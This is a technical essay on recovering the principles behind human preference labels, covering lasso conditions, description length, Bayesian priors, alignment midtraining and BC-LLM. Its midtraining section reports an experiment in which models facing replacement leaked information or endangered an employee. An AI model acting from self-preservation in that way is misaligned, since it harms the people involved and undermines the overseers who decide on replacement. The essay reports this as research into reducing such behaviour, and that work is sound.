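*Joint-sparse recovery from multiple measurements* (2009) gives a version of the condition for one particular set of principles, which is more informative about the 100 comparisons. In those comparisons, every change to the weights that leaves the predictions the same involves H. The condition holds for the set of D and W, and fails for any set that includes H. So L1 would recover the raters' weights exactly if they cared only about detail and length. If they also cared about honesty, L1 would still return zero for H, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake.

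Checking the null-space property is difficult with many candidates. Mutual coherence, written $\mu$, is easier to compute. It is the largest correlation, ignoring sign, between two principles' votes, and a low value guarantees recovery of lists with

$$k<\tfrac12\Big(1+\frac1\mu\Big).$$

D and W have a correlation of 0.8, so the guarantee covers only lists of one principle. For a list of five, every correlation would have to be below 0.11, and for a list of 30, below 0.017. Real votes will almost never meet these limits. Two unrelated principles that vote on all of ICAI's 65 training pairs would typically have a correlation of about 0.12 by chance. With 800 pairs it would be about 0.035, which is still above the limit for a list of 30. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) explains that even for votes designed to overlap as little as possible, the number of pairs needed for this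 kind of guarantee grows with the square of the list length $k$. A list of 30 would need about 36 times as many pairs as a list of five. Low coherence is sufficient but not necessary, so L1 may still succeed without it.

### How the lasso can choose the wrong principle

Noise makes it harder to select the right list. In *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, Zhao and Yu (2006) asked when the lasso selects exactly the right variables, with the right signs, as the data grow without limit. Their answer for linear regression is the irrepresentable condition:

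$$\big|\,C_{21}C_{11}^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(w_{(1)})\,\big|<1\quad\text{for every irrelevant variable.}$$

$C_{11}$ holds the correlations among the relevant variables, $C_{21}$ holds those between the irrelevant and relevant variables, and $w_{(1)}$ holds the relevant variables' true weights. The test for an irrelevant variable is to regress it on the relevant ones, multiply each coefficient by the sign of the corresponding true weight, and add the results. If the sum has an absolute value of 1 or more, the lasso is unreliable however much data there is.

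Suppose raters follow two principles. They favour the more cautious response in medical conversations and the response that handles more errors in coding conversations. The two principles never apply to the same pair, so their votes are uncorrelated. A third candidate, "select the more careful response", doesn't influence the raters. But it applies to both kinds of conversation and agrees with each true principle on about 92% of that principle's pairs. If there are equally many medical and coding pairs, its correlation with each principle is 0.6. These sum to $0.6+0.6=1.2$, so the condition fails.

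This happens because the irrelevant principle can partly replace both true ones. Giving it a small weight $\varepsilon$ lets the true weights each fall by $0.6\varepsilon$, which reduces the L1 penalty by $0.2\varepsilon$ overall. The misfit rises only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so for a small enough $\varepsilon$ the penalty always falls by more than the misfit rises.

The size of the error can be calculated for linear regression with unlimited data, assuming the three sets of votes are on the same scale, both true weights are 1 and the misfit is half the mean squared error. For $\lambda$ up to 0.7, the lasso gives each true principle a weight of $1-1.43\lambda$ and the irrelevant one a weight of $0.71\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.1$, these weights are 0.86 and 0.07. Between 0.7 and 1.2, only the irrelevant principle remains, so a strong preference for brevity would replace the two specific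 rules that raters follow with a vague one that they don't follow.

If the raters instead disliked extra error handling, the total would be $0.6-0.6=0$, and the lasso could select the right two. Zhao and Yu showed both cases with 1,000 simulated observations and an irrelevant variable built from two-thirds of each relevant one. When the true effects were 2 and 3, the lasso picked up the irrelevant variable first and never dropped it. When the effects were −2 and 3, a suitable $\lambda$ gave the right list.

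Zhao and Yu drew random sets of correlations and counted how often the condition held. With 64 variables, it held in 68.6% of draws when eight were relevant, in 4.3% when 16 were, and in none of 1,000 draws when 32 were. With 128 variables, 32 of them relevant, it held in less than 1% of draws. Principles' votes are not random draws, so these figures don't transfer directly, but choosing 30 principles from 100 candidates is well within the range where the condition rarely held. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) also attributes the lasso's tendency to select many irrelevant variables to this condition. Meeting the condition protects only against selecting irrelevant variables. *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) adds that the lasso will miss some true effects unless they are large enough.

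The estimated weights are more trustworthy than the list of selected principles. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) shows that the estimated weights can still converge to the true weights when the condition fails. In the example, the irrelevant weight shrinks towards zero along with $\lambda$ but doesn't reach it. An analyst is more likely to find the right principles by ignoring tiny weights, or by using the lasso to shorten the list and then comparing all subsets of what is left, than by reporting every nonzero weight.

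### What changes with binary labels

These theorems concern measurements on a continuous scale, but a preference label has only two values. The result on identical votes applies unchanged to these labels, since it requires only that the misfit depend on the weights through $Vw$. *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection* (2016) describes a generalised version of the irrepresentable condition that covers other kinds of regression. This version also fails easily, and it can hold by so small a margin that it is hard to both select the right model and estimate its weights well.

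In logistic regression, the relevant correlations give more weight to pairs on which raters are closely divided. A pair that would split raters evenly counts about five times as much as one that would split them 95 to 5. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on the strength of the raters' preferences as well as on the principles' votes.

Binary labels can also leave a principle with no best finite weight. If the principle matches every label to which it applies, a larger weight always improves the fit. This is common with narrow principles. In one of Clifford and colleagues' AlpacaEval constitutions, half of the 30 principles applied to no more than two of the 520 training pairs, and half matched every label where they applied. A penalty on large weights keeps them finite. The average accuracy of those principles fell from 88% on the training pairs to 59% on the test pairs, which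 is a good reason to keep the weights small as well.

The theory applies less directly to a language-model judge that reads the constitution as text, because such a judge has no explicit weights and its verdict may not be a sum of votes.

### Limits on length in existing methods

| Method | Limit | Reason for the setting |
|---|---|---|
| ICAI | At most $n$ principles, usually 5 | Accuracy on the cats-and-colours data levelled off at 5 |
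| ICAI | Each principle must apply to at least 10% of pairs | Very specific rules may not generalise |
| WIMHF | 32 features, about 4 active per pair | More features were redundant and hardly improved prediction |
| Clifford and colleagues | 30 principles | Gains were marginal after 20 to 30 |

Findeis and colleagues describe $n$, the maximum number of principles, as regularization, because a small $n$ limits how far the constitution can overfit. Their test data came from three known principles, but a cap of five worked better than a cap of three, because under the lower cap a duplicate or badly worded rule takes the place of a principle that is needed. So the true number of principles may not be the best cap, even when it is known.

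Clifford and colleagues chose a length of 30 principles by measuring the accuracy of majority vote, because testing a language-model judge at every length would have needed many more calls. Under priority vote, weak principles can't outvote better ones, so the best length could well differ. The gap between five and 30 therefore reflects the executor and the data as well as the raters' values.

The 10% filter matters most for rare but serious topics. Movva and colleagues, who developed WIMHF, found that complying with violent or illegal requests lowered a response's win rate by 14 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where this feature occurred in 9% of pairs. In PRISM, giving substantive information in reply to a question about abortion raised the win rate by 11 points and occurred in 4% of pairs. If the matching principles applied at the same rates according to an annotator model, ICAI's filter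 would discard both. Findeis and colleagues similarly note that social and cultural biases often affect small parts of a dataset, so a search limited to broad principles may miss them.

WIMHF limits the features available to describe a pair, rather than the features that predict the label, so a feature stays in the analysis even if the raters are indifferent to it. Movva and colleagues advise using more features for more varied datasets, and more active features per pair for long responses.

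### Counting bits

The minimum description length principle offers a way to set the exchange rate between fit and brevity. It measures both in bits and favours the explanation with the smallest total. Imagine sending the 100 labels to someone who already has the responses and every candidate principle's votes. Without an explanation, each label takes one bit. With D, the sender can use a code in which an outcome of probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. Since 70% of the labels match D, the average cost per label is

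$$-0.7\log_2 0.7-0.3\log_2 0.3\approx 0.88\text{ bits}.$$

The sender must also identify the principle. Picking one of 100 candidates takes $\log_2 100\approx 6.6$ bits, and stating the 70% rate to a sensible precision takes about 3.3 more.

| Explanation | Bits for the labels | Bits for the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| D | 88 | 10 | 98 |
| W | 92 | 10 | 102 |
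| D and W, or D and H | 88 | 19 | 107 |

Including D saves slightly more bits on the labels than it takes to state D. A second principle takes about nine more bits to state and saves none, because the best weight for W alongside D is zero and H doesn't favor either response in any comparison. When every principle takes about the same number of bits to state, counting these bits amounts to an L0 penalty with a definite $\lambda$. Zhao and Yu note that methods of this kind select the right variables given enough data, even where the lasso fails, but that the search becomes intractable with more than a few candidates.

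The answer depends on the code. If the receiver has no list of candidates, the sender has to write the principle out, which takes roughly one bit per character in English. D, "Select the more detailed response", has 33 characters, so it takes about 33 bits to send but saves only 12 on 100 labels. The shortest message for those labels therefore includes no principle. W's sentence is seven characters shorter than D's, and D saves only about four more bits on the labels, so W gives a shorter message than D. With 1,000 labels in the same proportions, D saves about 44 more bits than W on the labels, so D gives a much shorter message.

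Findeis and colleagues present ICAI as compression, but its formula maximises agreement with the labels under a cap on the number of principles, without counting bits. Their 65 AlpacaEval training labels take at most 65 bits, while five principles the length of "select the response that provides a numbered list format" take about 280. The constitution is a compression only in the looser sense that five sentences are much quicker to read than 65 pairs of responses. The cap also doesn't penalise long principles. Clifford and colleagues list an ICAI+ principle that favours accurate, usable steps, with an exception that puts accuracy first when getting the steps right is the main point, and all of this counts as one principle.

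### Are people's values sparse?

The practical case for short lists is strong. People can read and dispute five principles, and 65 labels could never determine 100 separate weights. A short list is therefore a reasonable summary of what the labels can support, whatever the raters' values are like.

There is some evidence that a few considerations also describe people's choices fairly well. Some raters in the Community Alignment dataset explained their choices in writing, and Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 of these explanations with WIMHF's features. A language model judged that 60.4% matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones. But people who write one brief sentence will mention few reasons however many they had, so this is better evidence for the features themselves than for sparsity.

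WIMHF's features achieved 93% of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting preferences on Chatbot Arena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues suggest that some datasets are harder to explain with simple rules. But most of the shortfall on HH-RLHF comes from the embeddings rather than from sparsity, as it does in the averages across datasets. The reward model's AUC was 0.789, compared with 0.647 for a linear model using the full embeddings and 0.587 for the sparse features.

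A deeper objection is that the length of an explanation depends on which candidate principles are available. Two earlier candidates were B, "select the response that is both longer and more detailed", and C, "if the longer response is the less detailed one, select the more detailed". Describing raters who follow only D takes one principle if D is on the list of candidates, but two if the list contains only B and C. For raters who follow only B, it is the other way round. In ICAI, the discoverer writes the candidates, so its phrasing partly determines which values look simple.

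Some values can be stated briefly in words but not as a short list of weights. "Refuse harmful requests and answer the rest" is a single sentence, but no fixed weight on refusing can express it, because refusing is right for some prompts and wrong for others. HH-RLHF combines labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, so a rule like this may be part of what WIMHF's features miss in that dataset.

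## What do prior assumptions decide, and where do they come from?

A preference for short lists is an assumption about which explanations are probable before anyone has seen a label. An analyst might also assume that most people dislike dishonest answers. Bayes' rule combines such assumptions with data. For a constitution $c$ and a set of labels $y$,

$$P(c\mid y)=\frac{P(y\mid c)\,P(c)}{P(y)}.$$

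Here $P(c)$ is the prior probability that $c$ describes how the raters choose. The likelihood $P(y\mid c)$ is the probability of these labels if it does, and $P(c\mid y)$ is the posterior probability. Dividing the posterior of one constitution by that of another cancels the awkward term $P(y)$:

$$\frac{P(c_1\mid y)}{P(c_2\mid y)}=\frac{P(y\mid c_1)}{P(y\mid c_2)}\cdot\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}.$$

### When labels can change the odds

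Suppose that raters who follow a principle choose the response it favours 70% of the time. In the 100 comparisons, "select the more detailed response" (D) matches four more labels than "select the longer response" (W), so the labels are $(0.7/0.3)^4\approx 30$ times as probable under D. An analyst who first thought W ten times as probable as D would then think D about three times as probable as W. With 1,000 labels in the same proportions, the analyst's starting opinion would hardly matter, because the odds in favour of D would be about 50 trillion to one.

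More labels don't help determine whether raters follow the principle "select the more honest response" (H). A constitution containing only the detail principle (D) and one containing both D and H assign the same probability to every label, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. If one analyst starts with odds of nine to one that raters care about honesty and another starts with one to nine, 10,000 labels will bring them to agree about detail but won't reduce their disagreement about honesty.

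The same contrast appears throughout the theory of inverse problems. *Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2018) proves that when a linear problem has exactly one solution, the posterior concentrates on it as the noise shrinks to zero, whatever the prior. More data usually weakens the prior's influence, but *A tutorial on the Bayesian statistical approach to inverse problems* (2023) makes an exception for non-identifiable systems.

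*The Bayesian Approach to Inverse Problems* (Dashti and Stuart, 2013) defines the solution of an inverse problem as the whole posterior distribution rather than a single best answer. In one example, the unknown is a material's permeability at every point, and the data are a finite number of noisy pressure measurements, which infinitely many permeability maps fit. In the paper's form of Bayes' theorem, the ratio of posterior to prior is proportional to the likelihood. Maps that fit equally well therefore have their prior probability multiplied by the same number, so the prior alone determines their probabilities relative to each other.

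Even if H doesn't affect the labels, they can still change its overall probability if the prior links H to a principle that does affect them. Suppose D and W start out equally probable, and the analyst assumes that raters who follow D have an 80% chance of also following H, while raters who follow W have a 40% chance. H then starts at 60%. If the labels are 30 times as probable under D as under W, H rises to 79%. The whole increase depends on the assumed link, which these labels cannot test.

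### Penalties as priors

The weights that minimise a penalised misfit are also the most probable weights under a matching prior. Taking the negative logarithm of the posterior density gives

$$-\ln p(w\mid y)=\text{misfit}(w)-\ln p(w)+\text{constant},$$

so the penalty $\lambda J(w)$ plays the part of $-\ln p(w)$. A Gaussian prior, the bell curve, has a density proportional to $e^{-w_j^2/2\tau^2}$ for each weight, which gives the L2 penalty with $\lambda=1/(2\tau^2)$. A Laplace prior has a sharp peak at zero and a density proportional to $e^{-|w_j|/b}$, which gives the L1 penalty with $\lambda=1/b$.

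For ridge regression, setting $\lambda=1$ assumes a 95% prior probability that a principle acting alone would split raters no more unevenly than 80 to 20. For the lasso, the corresponding limit is 95 to 5. Someone who knows something about raters can dispute these figures much more easily than a bare value of $\lambda$.

Fitting with a penalty gives only the peak of the posterior, which can be misleading. The lasso gives H a weight of zero. But H never favors either response in a comparison, so if the prior treats the weights as independent, the labels leave the distribution of H's weight unchanged from the prior. With $\lambda=1$, the Laplace prior gives a 43% probability that honesty affects raters more strongly, in either direction, than the 0.85 fitted for detail. The Gaussian prior gives 23%.

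Without the ten conflict pairs, the prior would also determine how weight is split between D and W. Unlimited labels would fix only the sum of the two weights, at 0.85, and ridge regression would give each about 0.42. Under the matching Gaussian prior, the 95% range for D's weight would still run from about −0.6 to 1.4, which includes negative values that would mean raters dislike detail.

### Priors that nobody wrote down

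According to *Operator learning meets inverse problems* (2025), the prior represents the modeller's beliefs and existing knowledge. In Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), much of the prior comes instead from language models and their prompts, and nobody states it.

If the discoverer never proposes a principle, its prior probability is in effect zero, and no labels can put it in the constitution. This can easily happen by chance. If the discoverer has a 1% chance of proposing a given principle for each of 100 pairs, the principle will be missing from about 37% of runs. The discoverer also proposes similar principles repeatedly. Clifford and colleagues found that ICAI's candidates on AlpacaEval formed one dominant cluster, while those from the refined method, ICAI+, were more varied.

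Treating all candidates as equally probable isn't neutral either. If the discoverer phrases a preference for detail in ten ways and a preference for honesty in one, detail starts with ten times the probability. ICAI's clustering step removes many duplicates, but the choice of how many clusters to use also affects the result. Findeis and colleagues warn that with too few clusters, good principles may never be tested.

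The wording of the generation prompt matters too. Findeis and colleagues compared their usual two prompts, one of which was slanted towards bad traits, with a single neutral prompt for generating one principle. In another variant, they gave the discoverer five labelled pairs at a time instead of one.

| Dataset | Usual prompts | Single neutral prompt | Five pairs at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, cats and colours | 87% | 82% | 83% |
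| Synthetic, truthful, helpful, polite | 92% | 89% | 98% |
| Synthetic, flipped | 84% | 63% | 69% |
| AlpacaEval, flipped labels | 66% | 66% | 72% |

Accuracy drops most on the flipped synthetic data, where the correct principles favour false, useless and rude answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which proposes the principles for the synthetic data, may seldom propose such principles without a slanted prompt. If so, it effectively has a prior against unpleasant explanations, which is a weakness in a tool for finding unpleasant biases. The size of the drop is uncertain because accuracy with the neutral prompt had a standard deviation of 31 points across six runs.

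Clifford and colleagues note that the judge applying the finished constitution can add missing criteria and settle conflicts according to its own background preferences. These preferences act as a prior on the labels themselves, since they affect predictions even when the constitution contains nothing relevant. When Findeis and colleagues wrote constitutions for two Chatbot Arena users, who had given only 9 and 12 labels, they changed the prompts so that the judge would follow the principles more closely than its own priors.

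Some of those background preferences come from training data that nobody chose for its values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen models on two ordinary instruction datasets and asked them 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. For one Llama model, training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, raised the probability of a neutral answer by one point and that of a supportive answer by 15.

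Later training on standard preference datasets did little to change these stances. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the preferred and rejected responses expressing nearly the same values. The preference data therefore gave little evidence for one stance on immigration over another, much as the 100 comparisons do on honesty.

### The same cheese preferences, two different values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models different priors and then trained both on the same chat transcripts, which expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. A person might have these preferences because they care about affordability, favour American products, or simply like cream cheese.

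1. The researchers wrote two specifications containing the same cheese preferences. One explained them by a concern for affordability and the other by support for America.
2. They took two copies of Llama 3.1-8B that had learned only from general text, and trained each on synthetic documents discussing one of the specifications. They call this stage midtraining because it falls between general pretraining and fine-tuning.
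3. They fine-tuned both copies on the identical set of cheese transcripts.

The released *Model Spec Midtraining* data include 6,400 documents for the pro-America model, in formats such as product reviews, podcast transcripts and internal reports. They explicitly describe an assistant called Llama that rates cheeses by whether they represent American identity, and 1,400 of them are filed under "Core Nationalistic Philosophy".

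Li and colleagues then measured how often each model expressed its specification's value on subjects the fine-tuning had not covered. The affordability model consistently preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. The pro-America model more often endorsed pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. The researchers repeated the training with four seeds.

As a control, they trained models on the documents and then on general instructions, without the cheese transcripts. These models expressed the values less, so the transcripts contributed something even though they were consistent with both values. Plausibly, the documents had tied the cheese preferences to a value, so learning the preferences strengthened that value. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* supports this account by reporting that the documents had to explain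 the behaviour as a consequence of the value, not just mention the two together.

The experiment is good evidence that a language model's earlier training can decide between explanations that fit its later training data equally well. But the model wasn't inferring anyone's values. Before training, there was no fact about which value the cheese transcripts expressed, and the documents helped determine which one the model acquired. Raters, however, already had their reasons when they chose a label, so a discoverer with the wrong prior will be wrong about those reasons. The discoverer's own training could well bias its explanations in a similar way, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

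### Do trained-in priors last?

Li and colleagues also tested midtraining on a more serious problem, in which models managing a company's email found information suggesting they might be replaced and had opportunities to leak information or put an employee in danger. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning on good behaviour reduced the average rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. With the comparison method, fine-tuning on examples with written-out reasoning, the rates were 48% and 14%.

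With up to 80,000 fine-tuning examples, that comparison method caught up on Qwen3-32B, as Bayes' rule would lead us to expect when the data do carry information about the right behaviour. However, both rates were near zero by then, so the test could no longer show much difference.

Bayes' rule also implies that no amount of irrelevant data should change a prior, but trained models behave differently. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an experiment with a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about fictional AI systems that behaved well, another on the same number about systems that behaved badly, and a third on neither. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

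On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three copies scored in the expected order. On most of the more realistic chat tests, the copy given documents about good behaviour and the copy given documents about bad behaviour scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the copy given neither. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the average scores of all three did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may simply have made the subject of alignment more prominent to the model.

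This result is compatible with the cheese experiment. OpenAI used stories about other AI systems, whereas Li and colleagues used documents that explained the model's own intended values, followed by examples of the intended behaviour. Li and colleagues had not tested their method against reinforcement learning, which was part of OpenAI's later training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) found similar fading with a different value, compassion for animals. Documents about this value worked better than instruction-tuning, but the advantage vanished after 5,000 samples of unrelated training.

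Google DeepMind adapted the method of Li and colleagues to Gemini 3 Flash, using documents that described a Gemini with certain good traits. Fine-tuning on conversations that showed the traits helped on all four safety tests, and midtraining helped on most. Getting any benefit from midtraining took many weeks, and early versions often damaged the model's general abilities. Some models could list the traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation, so even a model's own statement of its principles may be a poor guide to what it will do.

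One of Google DeepMind's failures shows that a prior can affect what a model learns even without midtraining. To teach a model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, the researchers gave it examples of doing so. The model began asking for clarification all the time, even for "What is 1+1?" The examples fitted both "ask when the request is unclear" and "always ask", and the model learned the broader rule. Mixing in ordinary training conversations helped with problems of this kind, presumably because the two rules lead to different replies in those conversations.

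### Can a prior be justified?

The labels cannot show whether the raters care about honesty, so any probability assigned to H needs some other justification. The usual default is to prefer simpler explanations, which favours leaving H out. This is weak as a claim about raters because people's values may not be simple, and simplicity can't even rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror-image explanations.

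Evidence about people is a better basis for a prior. *Building Population-Informed Priors for Bayesian Inference Using Data-Consistent Stochastic Inversion* (2024) notes that even infinite data and a perfect model may leave some directions undetermined, and uses data on a population to build the prior for an individual. An analyst could similarly build a prior from other preference datasets in which responses varied in honesty. If raters favoured honesty in 18 of 20 such datasets, a probability of about 90% for H would be defensible, and further datasets could show it to be wrong.

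A prior built from other raters' labels would still be a guess about these particular raters, because populations differ. Findeis and colleagues tested the principle "select the response that emphasizes neutrality over providing information" on three datasets. Where it applied, it matched 58% of the labels in PRISM, 50% in AlpacaEval and 41% in Chatbot Arena. A prior built from PRISM would have favored the principle for Chatbot Arena, where most of the relevant labels went against it, and a prior built from Chatbot Arena would have made the opposite mistake on PRISM.

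Prior assumptions could also come from public deliberation. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists public feedback among the influences on the company's specification, and argues that people need to be able to question how models treat them. Such a process can make a choice of principles more legitimate. But participants say how models should behave, which is only indirect evidence of why a group of raters preferred certain responses.

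The case for using moral argument starts from the fact that someone has to decide whether to include H. A model trained on a constitution without H will still meet questions where an honest answer competes with a pleasing one, and leaving H out affects how it answers them. If two constitutions fit the labels equally well and one would produce a more honest assistant, a developer has a good reason to choose that one.

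The objection to using a moral prior is that the constitution would no longer describe what the raters value. Someone reading "select the more honest response" in a list inferred from human labels will take it as a finding about people. A moral prior could also hide what an audit is meant to find. Raters in Community Alignment penalised responses that emphasised sustainability, and an analyst who is sure that decent people care about the environment will conclude that sustainability was off topic. That is probably right, but the analyst would conclude the same about raters who really were hostile to sustainability.

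I think the objection is right about putting moral views into the probabilities, but not about using them to decide what to train. A developer can estimate a 50% chance that raters care about honesty and still include H, because a dishonest assistant would do more harm than an unnecessary principle. The developer then openly uses one constitution for training and offers a different one as an explanation of the labels.

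The separation can't be complete, because calling something a rater's value involves judging what counts as a mistake. For example, an analyst who treats a preference for confident answers as a mistake about the truth relies partly on a view of what sensible people want.

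## How can uncertainty over principle sets be computed and reported?

Each possible explanation of the labels should be reported with its probability, which we can calculate by hand for the 100 comparisons. We compare three explanations. Raters may follow only "select the more detailed response" (D), only "select the longer response" (W), or both with equal weight, so that the two principles cancel when they conflict. Under each explanation, we assume that raters choose the response it favours 70% of the time, and choose at random when it favours neither.

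On the 90 pairs where D and W agree, all three explanations favour the same response, so they give those labels the same probability. Only the ten conflict pairs, where seven labels match D and three match W, can distinguish between them:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(\text{conflict labels}\mid\text{D alone})&=0.7^7\times0.3^3\approx0.00222\\
P(\text{conflict labels}\mid\text{W alone})&=0.3^7\times0.7^3\approx0.00008\\
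P(\text{conflict labels}\mid\text{both equally})&=0.5^{10}\approx0.00098
\end{aligned}
$$

With equal priors, dividing each figure by their sum gives the posterior. With unequal priors, we first multiply each figure by its prior.

| Assumption | D alone | W alone | Both equally | Length plays a part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal priors | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Priors of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
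| "Both" left out | 0.97 | 0.03 | – | 0.03 |

The labels are the same in every row. An analyst who never considers "both" is 97% sure of D alone, because the only other explanation on the list fits the labels badly. An explanation's posterior probability depends on which others are on the list, so the choice of list can matter more than the labels do. Here, leaving out "both" lowers the probability that raters care about length at all from 32% to 3%.

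The exact form of "both" matters less. Suppose it allows a range of balances between the two principles, with the rate at which raters choose the more detailed response in a conflict uniformly distributed between 30% and 70%. With equal priors, the three posteriors become 0.66, 0.02 and 0.32.

### Bayesian variable selection

With more candidates, an analyst can let each principle be in or out of the explanation and compute a posterior over all the resulting sets. Statisticians call this Bayesian variable selection. The weights of the principles in a set $S$ are unknown, so the method averages over them:

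$$P(S\mid y)\ \propto\ P(S)\int P(y\mid w,S)\,p(w\mid S)\,dw.$$

The integral penalizes long lists of principles even without an explicit penalty term, because each added principle spreads the prior over more combinations of weights, most of which fit the labels badly.

If every set made from D and W has the same prior probability, and every weight has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, the posterior probabilities after the 100 comparisons are 0.72 for D alone, 0.04 for W alone, 0.24 for both together and about 0.001 for neither. With a standard deviation of 3, D alone rises to 0.85 and both together falls to 0.10. An analyst who picks a very wide prior for the weights to seem neutral is therefore in effect favouring smaller sets.

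"Select the more honest response" (H) never votes, so its posterior probability still equals its prior.

Three candidate principles form only eight sets, but 100 form about $10^{30}$, which is too many to score one by one, so programs sample them. In the Metropolis–Hastings method, the program starts with one set and repeatedly proposes a change to it. It always accepts changes that raise the posterior (after a correction for how often it proposes each change) and sometimes accepts changes that lower it. In the long run, the share of steps it spends on each set matches that set's posterior probability.

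An analyst who has run Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) already has the table of votes needed for this calculation, and could do it without further calls to a language model. The result would cover only the principles that the discoverer proposed.

### BC-LLM: searching without a fixed list

*Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for a fixed list of candidates. Its method, BC-LLM, predicts a label from a small number $K$ of concepts, which are questions such as "Does the note mention the patient smoking?" A language model answers each question for each example, and a logistic regression combines the answers. For preference labels, each concept would be a principle and each answer would be a vote.

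1. A language model extracts short key phrases from every example and uses the most predictive ones to write an initial list of $K$ concepts.
2. The program drops one concept from the list.
3. It picks a random half of the data and finds the key phrases that best predict the labels there, given the concepts that remain. A language model reads these phrases and proposes about ten replacements.
4. The language model answers each proposed question for every example.
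5. The program picks one of the proposed concepts and uses the other half of the data to decide whether to accept it or keep the old one.
6. It moves on to the next concept. After several rounds, the lists it has recorded along the way serve as a sample from the posterior.

In the simplest version, with a single proposal, the program accepts a new list $c'$ in place of the current list $c$ with probability

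$$\alpha=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{P(y_{\text{rest}}\mid y_{\text{half}},c')}{P(y_{\text{rest}}\mid y_{\text{half}},c)}\right\}.$$

Here $y_{\text{half}}$ holds the labels that informed the proposal and $y_{\text{rest}}$ holds the others. Suppose $K=1$, the current principle is D, the proposal is W, and $y_{\text{rest}}$ contains labels for five conflict pairs, four of which match D. W then matches three fewer labels than D. With the 70% rate fixed, the ratio is $(0.3/0.7)^3\approx0.08$, so the program switches to W about 8% of the time. It would always accept a switch from W to D.

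Splitting the data is a compromise. If the language model proposed concepts without seeing any data, most would be irrelevant and the search would be slow. If it saw all the data, and we treated its proposals as draws from the posterior, the formula would accept them all, including bad ones.

### What the theorem guarantees

Feng and colleagues proved that BC-LLM finds the best concepts with enough data, even when the language model's proposals are poor and inconsistent. Let $L(c)$ be the average log-probability that a list of concepts $c$, with the best possible weights, would assign to new labels, and let $\mathcal C^*$ be the set of lists with the highest $L$. They showed that as the data grow, the share of the posterior sample in $\mathcal C^*$ approaches 100%.

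This describes the total probability of $\mathcal C^*$ but not how that probability divides among tied lists. The proof rules out ties by assuming a single best list, apart from the order of its concepts, with a definite gap between it and the next best. It also assumes that no concept in a list is redundant given the others. Preference labels would break these conditions if D and W always voted alike or if H were a candidate.

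When two lists tie, the acceptance ratio doesn't favour either, so the time BC-LLM spends on each depends mainly on how often the language model proposes it. A report of "60% D, 40% W" would then mainly reflect those proposal rates.

Another condition is that the language model always has at least some minimum chance of proposing a suitable replacement. The user also fixes $K$ in advance, so BC-LLM can't represent uncertainty about how many principles the raters use. If they use two and $K$ is four, the other two places are filled by something other than the raters' principles.

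### How well it works

In the most relevant experiment, Feng and colleagues took real clinical notes and simulated a label for each from five concepts: whether the note mentioned alcohol, smoking or recreational drugs, and whether it implied that the patient was unemployed or retired. They didn't tell the language model what the label meant. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted new labels as well as a model given those five concepts. It also recovered the concepts better than two other methods based on language models.

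Preference labels would be much harder. Each planted concept changed the label's log-odds by 4 or 5, and a change of 4 raises a 50% chance to 98%. The weight of D in the 100 comparisons is only 0.85, which raises a 50% chance to 70%.

BC-LLM was 68.0% accurate across 37 tasks of telling related bird species apart, compared with 66.4% for a standard image network, a difference well within the margin of error. In a hospital's data on heart-failure patients, adding four concepts from the clinical notes raised the AUC for predicting readmission from 0.60 to 0.64. Four clinicians rated the relevance of those concepts at 2.5 out of 3, compared with 2.1 or less for the concepts and variables from the other models.

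The probabilities published for the hospital example are also rough. All of them, from 6% to 76%, are multiples of 1/17 after rounding, which suggests that they come from only 17 recorded lists. Even if those lists were independent, a probability of 29% would have a standard error of 11 percentage points. They are far from independent, because each list differs from the previous one by at most one concept. Feng and colleagues recommend more rounds for measuring uncertainty, but the ten they suggest would still give a small sample.

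### Has anyone applied this to preference labels?

None of BC-LLM's published tests uses preference labels, and no published method seems to compute a posterior over whole sets of plain-language principles from such labels. Several recent methods address part of this problem.

*Bayesian Test-Time Inference of Task-Aligned Similarity from Weak Interactive Feedback* (2026) comes close to computing uncertainty over principle sets. Its method keeps a joint posterior over the target a person is looking for and the criterion that best explains their feedback, which can include pairwise choices, modeled with Bradley–Terry. Summing the posterior over targets gives a probability for each criterion. But the method assumes one criterion at a time, so it can't represent two criteria applying together.

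*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses Metropolis–Hastings to sample the weights behind a person's pairwise choices. This gives uncertainty about how much each consideration matters, but not about which considerations to include. Two Bayesian reward models represent other kinds of uncertainty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) treats the weights on hidden reward factors as uncertain, but those factors aren't expressed as sentences. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) uses readable concepts and models uncertainty about how strongly a response shows each one.

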